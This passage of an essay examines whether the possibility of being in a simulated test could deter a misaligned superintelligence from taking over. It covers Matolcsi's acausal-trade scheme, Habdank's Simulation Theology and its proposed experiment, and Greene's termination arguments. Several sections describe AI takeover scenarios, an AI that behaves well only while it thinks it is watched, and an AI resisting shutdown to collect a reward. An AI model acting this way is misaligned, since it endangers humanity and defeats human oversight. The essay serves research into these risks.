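The offer could be larger for an AI with limited ambitions, such as one that wants only to survive. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, give it a 50% chance if it merely left people alone, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. Such an AI has little use for one more planet, so even a small probability of a test could persuade it.

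Decent simulators could not give some AIs the reward they wanted, such as planets on which to torture people. Matolcsi would try to find a substitute that such an AI valued as much, but he accepts that there might be none. He also thinks an AI might dismiss the whole argument, as many shrewd people do, and take Earth.

### Whether anyone would pay

The offer depends on future people who have already survived. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, advised readers of Matolcsi's post to promise only to consider the scheme carefully later, rather than to run it, because he thought bargains of this kind could be dangerous.

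Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory, doubted that any promise made today could bind people after superintelligence. He compared such a promise to a child's resolution to spend all his adult money on comic books and action figures, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult would probably honour a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money that way. Dai replied that each additional sum of money matters less to us as we get richer, whereas future utilitarians might value their last planet as much as their first.

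Matolcsi wanted a commitment because he had the same worry about himself. He would gladly give up ten planets today to save his friends, but a million years after surviving, he might find the trade absurd. In the same discussion, Turchin pointed out that the young AI won't know whether humans will keep the promise either, and suggested that the AI would put the chance that they do at 50%. This halves p, so the simulators only have to double the reward. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, thought no commitment was necessary in most cases.

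Nate Soares had a different reason for doubting that the survivors would give up any planets. He guessed that one large universe offers more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so the survivors would do better to keep their planets. Matolcsi found this baffling, since many people think saving everyone on Earth is obviously worth a few planets. His argument requires only that a small group of these people keep control over their own resources.

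### Whether enough civilisations survive

Soares's main objection was about numbers, and he stated it in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches and every outcome happens in some branch. The people who give up resources live in branches where alignment succeeded, and the people they save live in branches where it failed.

Soares thinks alignment is more likely to have the same outcome in almost every branch, and that we just don't know which. Giving it a 20% chance therefore doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20% of branches. If we are failing, the branches where humanity survives may be extremely rare. He calculated that if success required 75 further coin tosses to go our way, the survivors could hardly obtain a single star for people in the failed branches, even if they traded away everything they had.

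The chance of winning 75 coin tosses in a row is about one in 3.8 × 10^22. Matolcsi cites figures from the philosopher Toby Ord that imply roughly 15 billion galaxies within reach. With 300 billion stars in each, the survivors control 4.5 × 10^21 stars, so they can offer about an eighth of a star for each branch that fails.

However, Matolcsi wants the AI to spare only a planet. If that means giving up only Earth's share of the Sun's light, an eighth of a star is about 260 million times what the AI would lose. Survivors who offered all their resources could compensate it for Earth's sunlight even if success depended on about 103 coin tosses. If they offered one part in 100 million, the limit would be about 76 tosses.

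Sunlight may be the wrong measure of what the AI loses by sparing humanity, because leaving people alive could also delay its expansion. By Ord's figures, each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If hostile aliens are expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the loss at up to one part in 100 million. He thinks people would agree to give up about one part in ten million of their resources as compensation. To make up for a one-year delay, alignment would then have to succeed in at least 0.2% of branches if there are no aliens, or 9% if the loss is one part in 100 million. So if delay is the main loss, the scheme works only if humanity's chances of aligning AI are reasonably good.

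Matolcsi saw no reason to count only branches that split from ours today, since civilisations that took a different path 200 years ago might also simulate AIs like ours. Soares replied that including more distant civilisations adds more failed ones to rescue. That is true, but it also adds more survivors, and how much each survivor must offer depends on the ratio of failures to survivors. Distance matters more to motivation, since people may care less about strangers on an Earth whose history split from theirs long ago.

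Greenblatt thought alien species might help too. He guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that the AI would need to expect about one part in 100 million of the total in return for sparing us. If evolved life controls only a thousandth of the total, it would have to give up one part in 100,000 of its share. The scheme then depends less on humanity's record and more on the generosity of aliens, about whom we know nothing.

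### Simulation or acausal trade

In Soares's view, the survivors simply offer the AI a large reward in their world in return for a small favour in its own. This is acausal trade, in which each side relies on its prediction of the other. Soares insisted that the argument did not depend on the simulations and that nobody was tricking the AI. Matolcsi says that, as far as he can tell, his own scheme is the same thing.

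The two descriptions involve the same reward but require the AI to reason differently. In a pure trade, the AI can be certain that it lives in base reality and still spare humanity, because the survivors, predicting that it will, give planets to an AI with the same goals somewhere else. An AI that considers only what its own actions cause would refuse, since nothing it does can cause that reward. Even this AI might spare humanity if it could be in a simulation, because it might then receive the reward itself. This is why Matolcsi wants to run real simulations.

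An AI that decides by expected resources would be indifferent between the survivors giving it ten planets in each of a million simulations and giving it ten million planets in one. An AI that decides mainly by whether it is probably in a simulation would be influenced more by the million simulations.

The trade also avoids the question of whether a superintelligence would recognise a simulation. Soares had argued that a simulation run by humans on today's computers could not fool an AI. Matolcsi agreed, but expects the descendants of a successful civilisation to make far more convincing simulations. Another participant, habryka, said that mature superintelligences would probably retaliate against attempts to fool young ones. He still thought that a trade without the deception could probably secure a planet for humanity.

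A further problem, suggested by Lucius Bushnaq, is that a hostile AI could, after taking over, simulate many young AIs and let them do as they pleased, so that a young AI would no longer expect its simulators to be human. Suppose humanity has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it won, which averages out to 1,000. If a hostile AI would run 100,000 simulations after winning, the young AI's probability of being in a human-run simulation would fall to about 1%.

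Extra simulations run by a hostile AI should not change the decision of an AI that values only real resources. They make it less likely that the AI is in a human test, but they also make it less likely, by the same factor, that it is in base reality. The expected gain and the expected loss from sparing humanity shrink in proportion, so sparing humanity remains as worthwhile as before. To change the decision, the hostile AI would have to reward simulated AIs for ignoring humanity, and Matolcsi doubts that it would give up more for one planet than people would give up for their lives. The simulations are a bigger problem for his scheme if the AI wants only to survive. It could take over the universe, simulate its own early existence many times and let every copy live forever, and Matolcsi admits that he doesn't know how to reason about that strategy.

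### Simulation Theology

Matolcsi hopes that a future AI will read his post and find it convincing. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) also relies on the AI's own suspicions, specifically that someone is testing its mercy. Under Habdank's Simulation Theology, proposed in 2026, developers would train a worldview into the AI. He borrows the mechanism from forensic psychology, citing research that links religious belief in constant surveillance to less antisocial behaviour among people with psychopathic traits.

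In this worldview, the creator of our universe is training human minds for missions in base reality, much as engineers train robots in simulation. Human lives supply the training data. An AI that kills, enslaves or manipulates people spoils the data, and the creator may intervene or end the run. A benevolent AI that arranges everyone's life also spoils the data, because the creator needs people to make their own choices.

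Under Habdank's decision rule, a harmful plan is irrational for the AI if its expected gain is smaller than the product of three quantities: the AI's confidence in the worldview, the probability that the plan triggers an intervention or the end of the run, and the value the AI places on the run continuing. If the AI's confidence is 1% and the probability is 10%, the plan is irrational if its expected gain is less than a thousandth of that value.

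Human history contains plenty of harm and the simulation has continued, so its creator must tolerate some, but nobody inside it, including the AI, can work out how much. Habdank concludes that a cautious AI would therefore inflict none. An AI could also read the same history as evidence that the limit is very high.

Unlike Matolcsi, he promises the AI no reward, because an AI that expected one might resist shutdown to collect it. The threat is the end of the whole simulation, which shutting down one AI would not cause. He also rules out any claim to know the creator's detailed wishes. Otherwise someone could fake a miracle or a message to take control of the AI, or the AI could appoint itself the creator's enforcer.

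Habdank reports no experiments. He has not trained the worldview into any model, and Nelson, Turchin and Matolcsi offer arguments without experiments as well. His paper does contain a detailed plan for testing his proposal. Researchers would start with identical models and give each a different kind of training:

- the full worldview
- ordinary safety training
- belief in an observer who sees everything but does nothing
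- a threat of shutdown, without the observer
- the idea that AI depends on human welfare, without a simulation
- a plain statement that human flourishing matters
- an equally elaborate cosmology that has nothing to do with safety
- the same rules of conduct as the worldview, without the story

They would also keep one model without further training, then compare how often each model deceives people, causes harm covertly or resists shutdown, both when it thinks someone is watching and when it does not. If the plain rules worked as well as the full worldview, Habdank would prefer the rules.

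Researchers could run a weaker version of the experiment without training, by putting each set of ideas into the instructions that an existing model reads before a conversation. The model might just play along, so good results would be only weak evidence. Even if the training experiment succeeded, the belief might not survive in a superintelligence that can examine the arguments for itself. Habdank would have developers tell the AI that the worldview is constructed and that nobody knows whether it is true. That is more honest than presenting it as fact, but it also gives the AI a reason to hold the belief less firmly.

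### Why good behaviour from fear is not alignment

An AI that spares humanity only because it might be in a test doesn't share its makers' goals, and people are safe only while it doubts that its world is real. One reader of Armstrong's list remarked that an AI that plays nice out of fear of God is still an AI that plays nice. That is a fair point about the day of the takeover, but the AI will keep learning afterward and could come to believe that its world is real.

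Suppose a superintelligence starts with a 50% probability that it is in a test that offers ten planets for sparing humanity, and a 50% probability that it is in base reality. Sparing humanity is then clearly worthwhile. As the superintelligence spreads to thousands of stars, it becomes less plausible that anyone would simulate so much for one test. When the probability of being in the test falls below 9%, the superintelligence does better to take Earth.

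Matolcsi answers that the AI must commit to sparing humanity while it is still unsure whether it is being tested. That could work, but only if the commitment survives every later improvement to the AI's mind. He concedes that ensuring this amounts to solving the alignment problem for the AI's successors, though he thinks a sensible AI would want to do that anyway.

An AI that spares humanity in case it is being tested will also do only what it thinks the testers reward. It could leave eight billion people alive on Earth, take the rest of the reachable universe, and never help them cure a disease. Matolcsi would offer a larger reward for help, but he still considers losing everything beyond Earth a huge tragedy on the view that more resources allow more good. He also warns that the takeover itself could be extremely violent, and agrees with Paul Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has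 about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

A test is also less informative if the AI fears it is being tested, as it would be with Cannell's fake god. Turchin therefore wants the evidence for a simulation to be weak, but weaker evidence would also deter the AI less.

Habdank agrees that an AI controlled only by fear stays safe only while it believes the threat. He wants the AI to value human flourishing for its own sake, with the watching creator as a backup. If his experiments showed that the AI behaved safely only because of the threat, he would count that against his proposal.

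## What people should do if they may be in such a test

People who take the AI-testing argument seriously have to decide how to live, much as a superintelligence that doubts its world is real has to decide how to treat us. Some writers think people should carry on as before. Others have recommended being more entertaining, avoiding certain experiments, or writing to the simulator.

### Reasons to act as if the world were real

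Tallinn ended his 2012 talk by saying that probably living in a simulation is "not a license to go crazy". One reason he gave for behaving as if we lived in a physical universe was that our actions still have consequences. He argued that nobody would run a simulation without caring about its results, so we can influence the simulators' world by changing what they find.

Tallinn's other reason is an analogy he credits to Michael Vassar. A man who thinks he is Napoleon knows that most people who think so are in mental institutions. He should still act as Napoleon would, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right. Similarly, some copies of us may live in the real universe, where nobody is supervising and a mistake with AI could affect much of the cosmos. Tallinn adds that in a deterministic world those copies will do whatever we do, so we would be abandoning them if we stopped taking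 the world seriously.

The argument from consequences gives little guidance, because we don't know which results we should want the simulators to get. One participant in the discussion of *Our Reality* said that if he were simulated for a purpose, only the conclusions the simulation's owners drew would matter. But if the owners were aliens, he had no idea what to hope for. If a paperclip maximiser is using our world to plan its wars, we might prefer it to learn nothing. The Napoleon argument doesn't require us to know anything about the simulators.

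Robert Miles gave a simpler reason for ignoring the question. He argued that a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as base reality, so the same actions are right in both and he would act roughly the same way in either. Another participant reasoned that nobody would simulate us unless our decisions resembled those that control vast resources, so we should act as we would want someone with that much influence to act. The participant made an exception for people who care only about their own short-term experiences, who can enjoy themselves whether or not they are simulated.

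### Weighing one real world against many simulated ones

How much a single real world should count depends on what is at stake there. Suppose you can give your money to a clinic that will help a thousand people, or to AI safety work that reduces the risk of human extinction by one in a million. Assume that 10^18 people will live in the future if humanity survives in base reality, but every simulation ends around the time superintelligence appears. The safety work then achieves nothing in a simulation, while the clinic helps a thousand people in every world, if simulated people are conscious.

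If there are N simulated worlds for every real one and people in all of them choose as you do, the totals are:

- clinic: 1,000 × (N + 1) people helped
- safety work: 10^18 × 10^-6 = 10^12 additional future people, on average

With a million simulated worlds, the clinics help about a billion people in total, and the safety work is still worth a thousand times as much. The two are equal at about a billion simulated worlds, and with a trillion, the clinics are a thousand times better.

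The result is the same for someone who doesn't believe that she chooses for her copies. She has one chance in N + 1 of living in the real world, so the safety work is worth 10^12 / (N + 1) to her and the clinic is worth 1,000. One participant objected that alien simulators invent civilisations that never existed, so we may have no real copies to worry about. This version of the argument still holds in that case, because it requires only some chance that our own world is the real one.

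The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the vast number of people who could live in the future. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the safety work saves 8,000 people on average in the real world, and the clinics match it when there are just seven simulated worlds for every real one. Someone who doesn't care about future generations, or doubts that humanity has much of a future, therefore has a better reason to let the simulation hypothesis change her priorities.

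### Hanson's advice

*How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) is the best-known argument for changing our conduct. Hanson recommends caring less about others, living more for today, being entertaining and praiseworthy, and trying to take part in pivotal events. He also suggests making our world look likely to become rich, and keeping any famous people around us happy and interested in us.

Readers on a mailing list soon pointed out to Hanson that this kind of speculation depends heavily on what the simulators want. Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in the essay, and Mark Walker gave an example. If the simulators want to study people who don't know they are simulated, and shut down worlds that find out, we should act as if we are not in a simulation. Hanson had argued that some awareness could be harmless. If the simulators' own history included many people who believed they were simulated,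 a world with too few of them might even be a problem.

Hanson's advice to be entertaining and to care less about others makes most sense if the simulators are watching us for fun. Simulators running an AI test would want to know what a civilisation builds, so entertaining them would not help. If they were testing our mercy, caring less about others would be the wrong choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether we are entitled to any prior views about the simulators' aims. People who propose that we are in an AI test do at least suggest a purpose, but their suggestions differ and call for different behaviour.

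The advice to care less about others has a basis that doesn't depend on the simulators' tastes. If simulators save computing power by leaving most people unconscious, helping a stranger may benefit no one. But if the world is real, the stranger is as conscious as you are, and you have to act without knowing which is true. The possibility that others are unconscious lowers the expected value of helping them, but gives no reason to prefer harming them.

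### Starting simulations of our own

Greene (2018) warns in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that if our world is simulated, running simulations of our own could lead the simulators to end it. If every simulated civilisation started its own simulations, the demand on the computer in base reality would grow without limit, and the easiest remedy would be to end any world that tried. Greene notes that programmers today usually stop a program that runs out of control, but he doesn't claim to know that simulators would do the same.

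Greene's main example is Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program to simulate millions of variations on her own life. The simulated Margarets can't tell that they are simulated. To prevent an endless series of nested simulations, the program ends any simulated life in which Margaret decides to run the program. Greene assigns a value of 1 to running it in base reality, −1 to running it inside a simulation, and 0 to not running it.

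Suppose there would be a million simulated Margarets, all of whom reason as she does. If she decides to run the program, she is almost certainly one of them, and the expected value is

(1 − 1,000,000) / 1,000,001 ≈ −1

Under evidential decision theory, which counts a choice as evidence about the chooser's situation, she should not run the program. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice would cause, she should run it if she thinks the chance that doing so would kill her is below 50%. But that chance rises as she becomes surer that she will run the program, because she is then more likely to be simulated, and it falls as she becomes surer that she won't, which makes running it look safer. Greene concludes that she has strong reason never to write the program. If she expects to refrain for reasons the real Margaret would share, she should also believe that she is not simulated.

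Applied to civilisations, this reasoning supports caution but also weakens the AI-testing argument. If civilisations generally refuse to simulate worlds like their own for fear of being shut down, there will be few such simulations for us to be in. Turchin and colleagues reply that at least some civilisations will accept the risk. They also point out that Greene's reasoning works best for ancestor simulations. Aliens who simulate humans are not in Margaret's position, because our decisions are much weaker evidence of theirs.

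Greene's warning requires fewer assumptions about motives than Hanson's advice, because every simulator has a limited computer. It still depends on simulators preferring to end a demanding world rather than slow it down, even though they could slow it down without anyone inside noticing. Greene considers whether they might instead alter the world so that its computers fail or its people lose interest in simulation, and replies that this would spoil the research. Slowing the world down would avoid that problem, though simulators in a hurry might not want to wait.

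Greene argues that even a small risk matters because the stakes are so high. He says that if physicists had found a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world, they would have needed extreme benefits to justify continuing. By that standard, we would need a very strong justification to simulate a civilisation as a test of our own. Testing AI in small virtual environments would not require one, because they need a limited and predictable amount of computation.

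### Testing whether we are simulated

Physicists led by Martin Savage proposed in 2012 that space in a simulated universe would be a grid, which might leave traces in the most energetic cosmic rays. Greene compares experiments that look for such evidence to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. The player learns very little if the gun doesn't fire, and can't use the answer if it does.

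Finding no sign of a simulation is weak evidence against one because simulators can program any observation we might make. Turchin and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment that looked for computer memory errors caused by radiation in base reality. Errors from that source should be equally common wherever the computer is. The observed errors became rarer in a shielded underground bunker, so ordinary radiation in our own world was causing them. This result rules out only one kind of simulation.

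Greene says a positive result might end the world, because people who know they are simulated no longer behave like people in an unsimulated history. He makes an exception for simulations designed to study what happens when people find out. A participant in the discussion of *Our Reality* suggested another exception, in which the owners are testing whether simulated minds can work out the truth and hack their way out. In that case, avoiding the experiments would mean failing the test.

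Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) responds to a New York Times article that gave the same warning as Greene. It argues that simulators could notice our discovery only if they were monitoring us, which we should expect them to do anyway. Such simulators could foresee the experiment and fake an ordinary result, or rewind the world afterwards, instead of ending it. Turchin and colleagues consider termination over glitches much less probable than termination over computing power, because simulators can likewise correct a flaw and run the world again.

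Greene rejects the comparison with Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. His own argument uses only finite values, so it does not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by infinity. That is a fair reply, but he still needs to estimate how often simulators would end a world that discovers it is simulated, compared with how often they would ignore or reward the discovery. He acknowledges that simulators' motives are hard to predict.

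There is also less to lose from a shutdown than he suggests. If we are in a simulation that will end in a few decades anyway, and discovering the truth ends it now, we lose those decades but not a future of 10^18 people, which we never had. Those decades still matter to eight billion people, but an experiment that helped a real civilisation survive could easily be worth the risk. A cosmic-ray experiment probably wouldn't do that.

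### If success ends the world too

In March 2001, Bostrom wrote on a mailing list that simulators would often end a simulation when its people became posthuman, because it would then take a lot of computing power to run. He therefore thought the best option to hope for was that posthuman civilisations lose interest in running simulations. On the same list, Robert Bradbury suggested to Hanson that simulators might want to see how many ways civilisations can "crash and burn" when they reach superintelligence, or what makes them decide not to build it. Such simulators would have a reason to keep the simulation going through the dangerous period.

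Turchin and colleagues expect a world like ours to end within tens to hundreds of years, soon after superintelligence appears, whatever the result. The main exception is a simulation built to resurrect the dead, because its makers would save everyone in it. One reader of *Our Reality* said it gave him a new worry, that the simulator would shut us down even if we succeeded at alignment.

This worry is no reason to work less on alignment. If we are in such a simulation, it ends whether or not our AI is aligned, but if we are in base reality, an aligned AI is far better. Alignment is therefore at least as good as misalignment in both cases, and we don't need to know how likely each case is. This reasoning would fail only if simulators ended successful worlds sooner than failed ones. Turchin and colleagues suggest something closer to the opposite, since a benevolent AI might merge with its creator.

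Another reader suggested that we could delay the end by pausing AI development, because the whole simulation would have to run longer. The pause would have to be temporary, since Miller and Turchin expect a simulation to end once its people make sure they will never build a superintelligence. A simulator with a fast enough computer would hardly notice the delay. A ten-year pause would give eight billion people 80 billion extra years of life in total, and Bostrom's planet-mass computer could run their brains for those ten years in about a fortieth of a microsecond.

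However, a simulator might also abandon worlds that take too long, and we cannot know how long it would wait. In base reality, the case for a pause depends on whether people would use the time to make AI safer. That is also a better reason to pause than how a simulator might respond.

If simulators run more copies of unpredictable worlds, a civilisation that makes its future certain will exist in fewer copies. One reader asked whether making the future less predictable would therefore make us more alive. Even if it would, that would be a terrible reason to leave the outcome of AI in doubt. The extra copies would be short-lived, and in base reality the doubt would include a serious chance of losing everything.

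### The letter to the simulator

In July 2025, Miller and Turchin wrote directly to the paperclip maximiser they suspect of running our world. They assume it has no kindness to appeal to, so they offer to be useful and ask it to keep the simulation going and make people more intelligent.

Miller and Turchin's best argument is that even a superintelligence can have blind spots. AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people, made blunders when researchers added one or two meaningless stones to the board. A mind with a different origin might see a weakness that the simulator cannot. Miller and Turchin also suggest that we could attack the simulator's plans to find their flaws, or let it practise diplomacy on us before it meets real aliens. And if the simulator may itself be simulated, treating us well could impress whoever is watching it.

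They ask for a discreet sign if the simulator is interested, preferably a large improvement in their wealth, health or intelligence. If it decides to end the world anyway, they ask it to explain its goals first, give them time to make a better case, and make the end as painless as possible.

The letter claims that keeping us running would take almost no extra computation, which is doubtful. Running our world for another century would take about as much computation as running a new one for a century, and a new world would let the simulator study a new species. The simulator might still want human advisers, but it could keep one human civilisation for that and delete the other copies.

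One reader asked whether a superintelligence able to run such simulations could fail to think of these arguments itself. The reply was that it runs trillions of worlds and ignores almost everything in them, so writing the letter slightly raises the chance that it learns of the arguments. For the same reason, it is unlikely to read the letter. Another reader pointed out that favours that changed history would ruin the simulator's data, so any favours would have to go unnoticed by journalists and scientists.

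One critic of the simulation argument, who accepts that we may well be simulated, objects that pleading or trading with simulators works only if they are listening and open to persuasion. That is a far stronger claim than that they exist. The critic also argues that if they cared about our well-being, we probably wouldn't be here. The letter avoids this second objection by appealing to the simulators' self-interest, but it doesn't adequately address the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we are in this kind of simulation, a 1% chance that the simulator would notice the letter, and a 1% chance that the letter would change its mind. The letter would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working. That might be enough to justify writing it, since it took little effort, but a simulator could also end a world for becoming too aware of the simulator.

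### What could count as evidence

*Our Reality* lists several predictions that Miller and Turchin call falsifiable. The main one is that our world will end or reset once we lose control to a superintelligence or ensure we never build one. They add that it might also end once we guarantee we will build only a certain type. Nobody would be left to confirm either prediction, and Miller and Turchin give no deadline after which our survival would refute them.

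Their other predictions concern glitches. Simulators who save computing power may leave visible flaws, but they can't let these flaws affect the AI that people build. A friend at OpenAI should therefore be less likely than a friend at a malaria charity to notice a real glitch, or to accept that it is one. People who work on AI may wonder whether they are simulated, as their counterparts in base reality do, but actual glitches shouldn't influence them.

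A survey could compare how often AI researchers and charity workers report strange events. It would be hard to learn anything from the result, because one group may be more sceptical than the other, and people in base reality also misremember things and see patterns that aren't there. The prediction is only about real glitches, so we would need a way to recognise one before we could test it.

Turchin and colleagues describe how people might see their simulation end. A computer can keep calculating for a few milliseconds after somebody switches it off, and if the simulation runs fast enough, those milliseconds could last for years inside. At the speed of Bostrom's planet-mass computer, one millisecond would be enough to simulate eight billion brains for about 400,000 years. Different parts of the simulation might fail at different times, perhaps starting with the stars. Such failures would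 be strong evidence that we live in a simulation, but they would come too late for the evidence to be much use.

People have discussed the simulation argument in public since 2001 and our world hasn't been shut down, which is some evidence that discussing it doesn't cause a shutdown. Turchin and colleagues warn that this evidence may be weak. If simulators ended 99 of every 100 worlds in which such discussions began, people in the remaining world would observe exactly what we observe. Even so, our own simulators, if we have any, have tolerated the discussion so far.

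### Whether the hypothesis excuses inaction

People could use the simulation hypothesis as an excuse to do nothing about AI risk. If civilisations nearly always die out, we are probably doomed whatever we do. If we are simulated, the simulators may restart the world after we destroy it. On this view, preventing extinction has its full value only if Bostrom's remaining option is true, which is that advanced civilisations lose interest in running simulations.

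That is a reason to give extinction less weight, but it justifies ignoring it only for someone who is nearly certain that our efforts are useless or our world is simulated. Someone who considers the three options equally likely, and counts the value of survival as zero in two of them, should still give survival a third of its former value, and a third of 10^18 future people is a very large number.

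The critic of pleading with simulators also doubts that we have much influence over AI. We may be like someone already going over a waterfall, who has less control than they had fifteen minutes earlier, when they could still have steered away. Preventing the Second World War might have affected AI alignment more than anything people do now, and an engineer who approves a small improvement to a company's software has very little power over the future. This doubt weakens the suggestion that we must be simulated because we are unusually influential. It also means most individuals can expect to achieve less by working on AI risk, whether or not the world is a simulation.

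The critic also doubts that a superintelligence would simulate us when it has so many better uses for its resources, just as a very rich person wouldn't collect thousands of stones and arrange them in prime-numbered piles. One reader replied that people would be very interested in simulating how life began, even though the first living things were far simpler than we are, so a superintelligence might be just as curious about us. If it is, it will want to see what people do when they believe the danger from AI is real.
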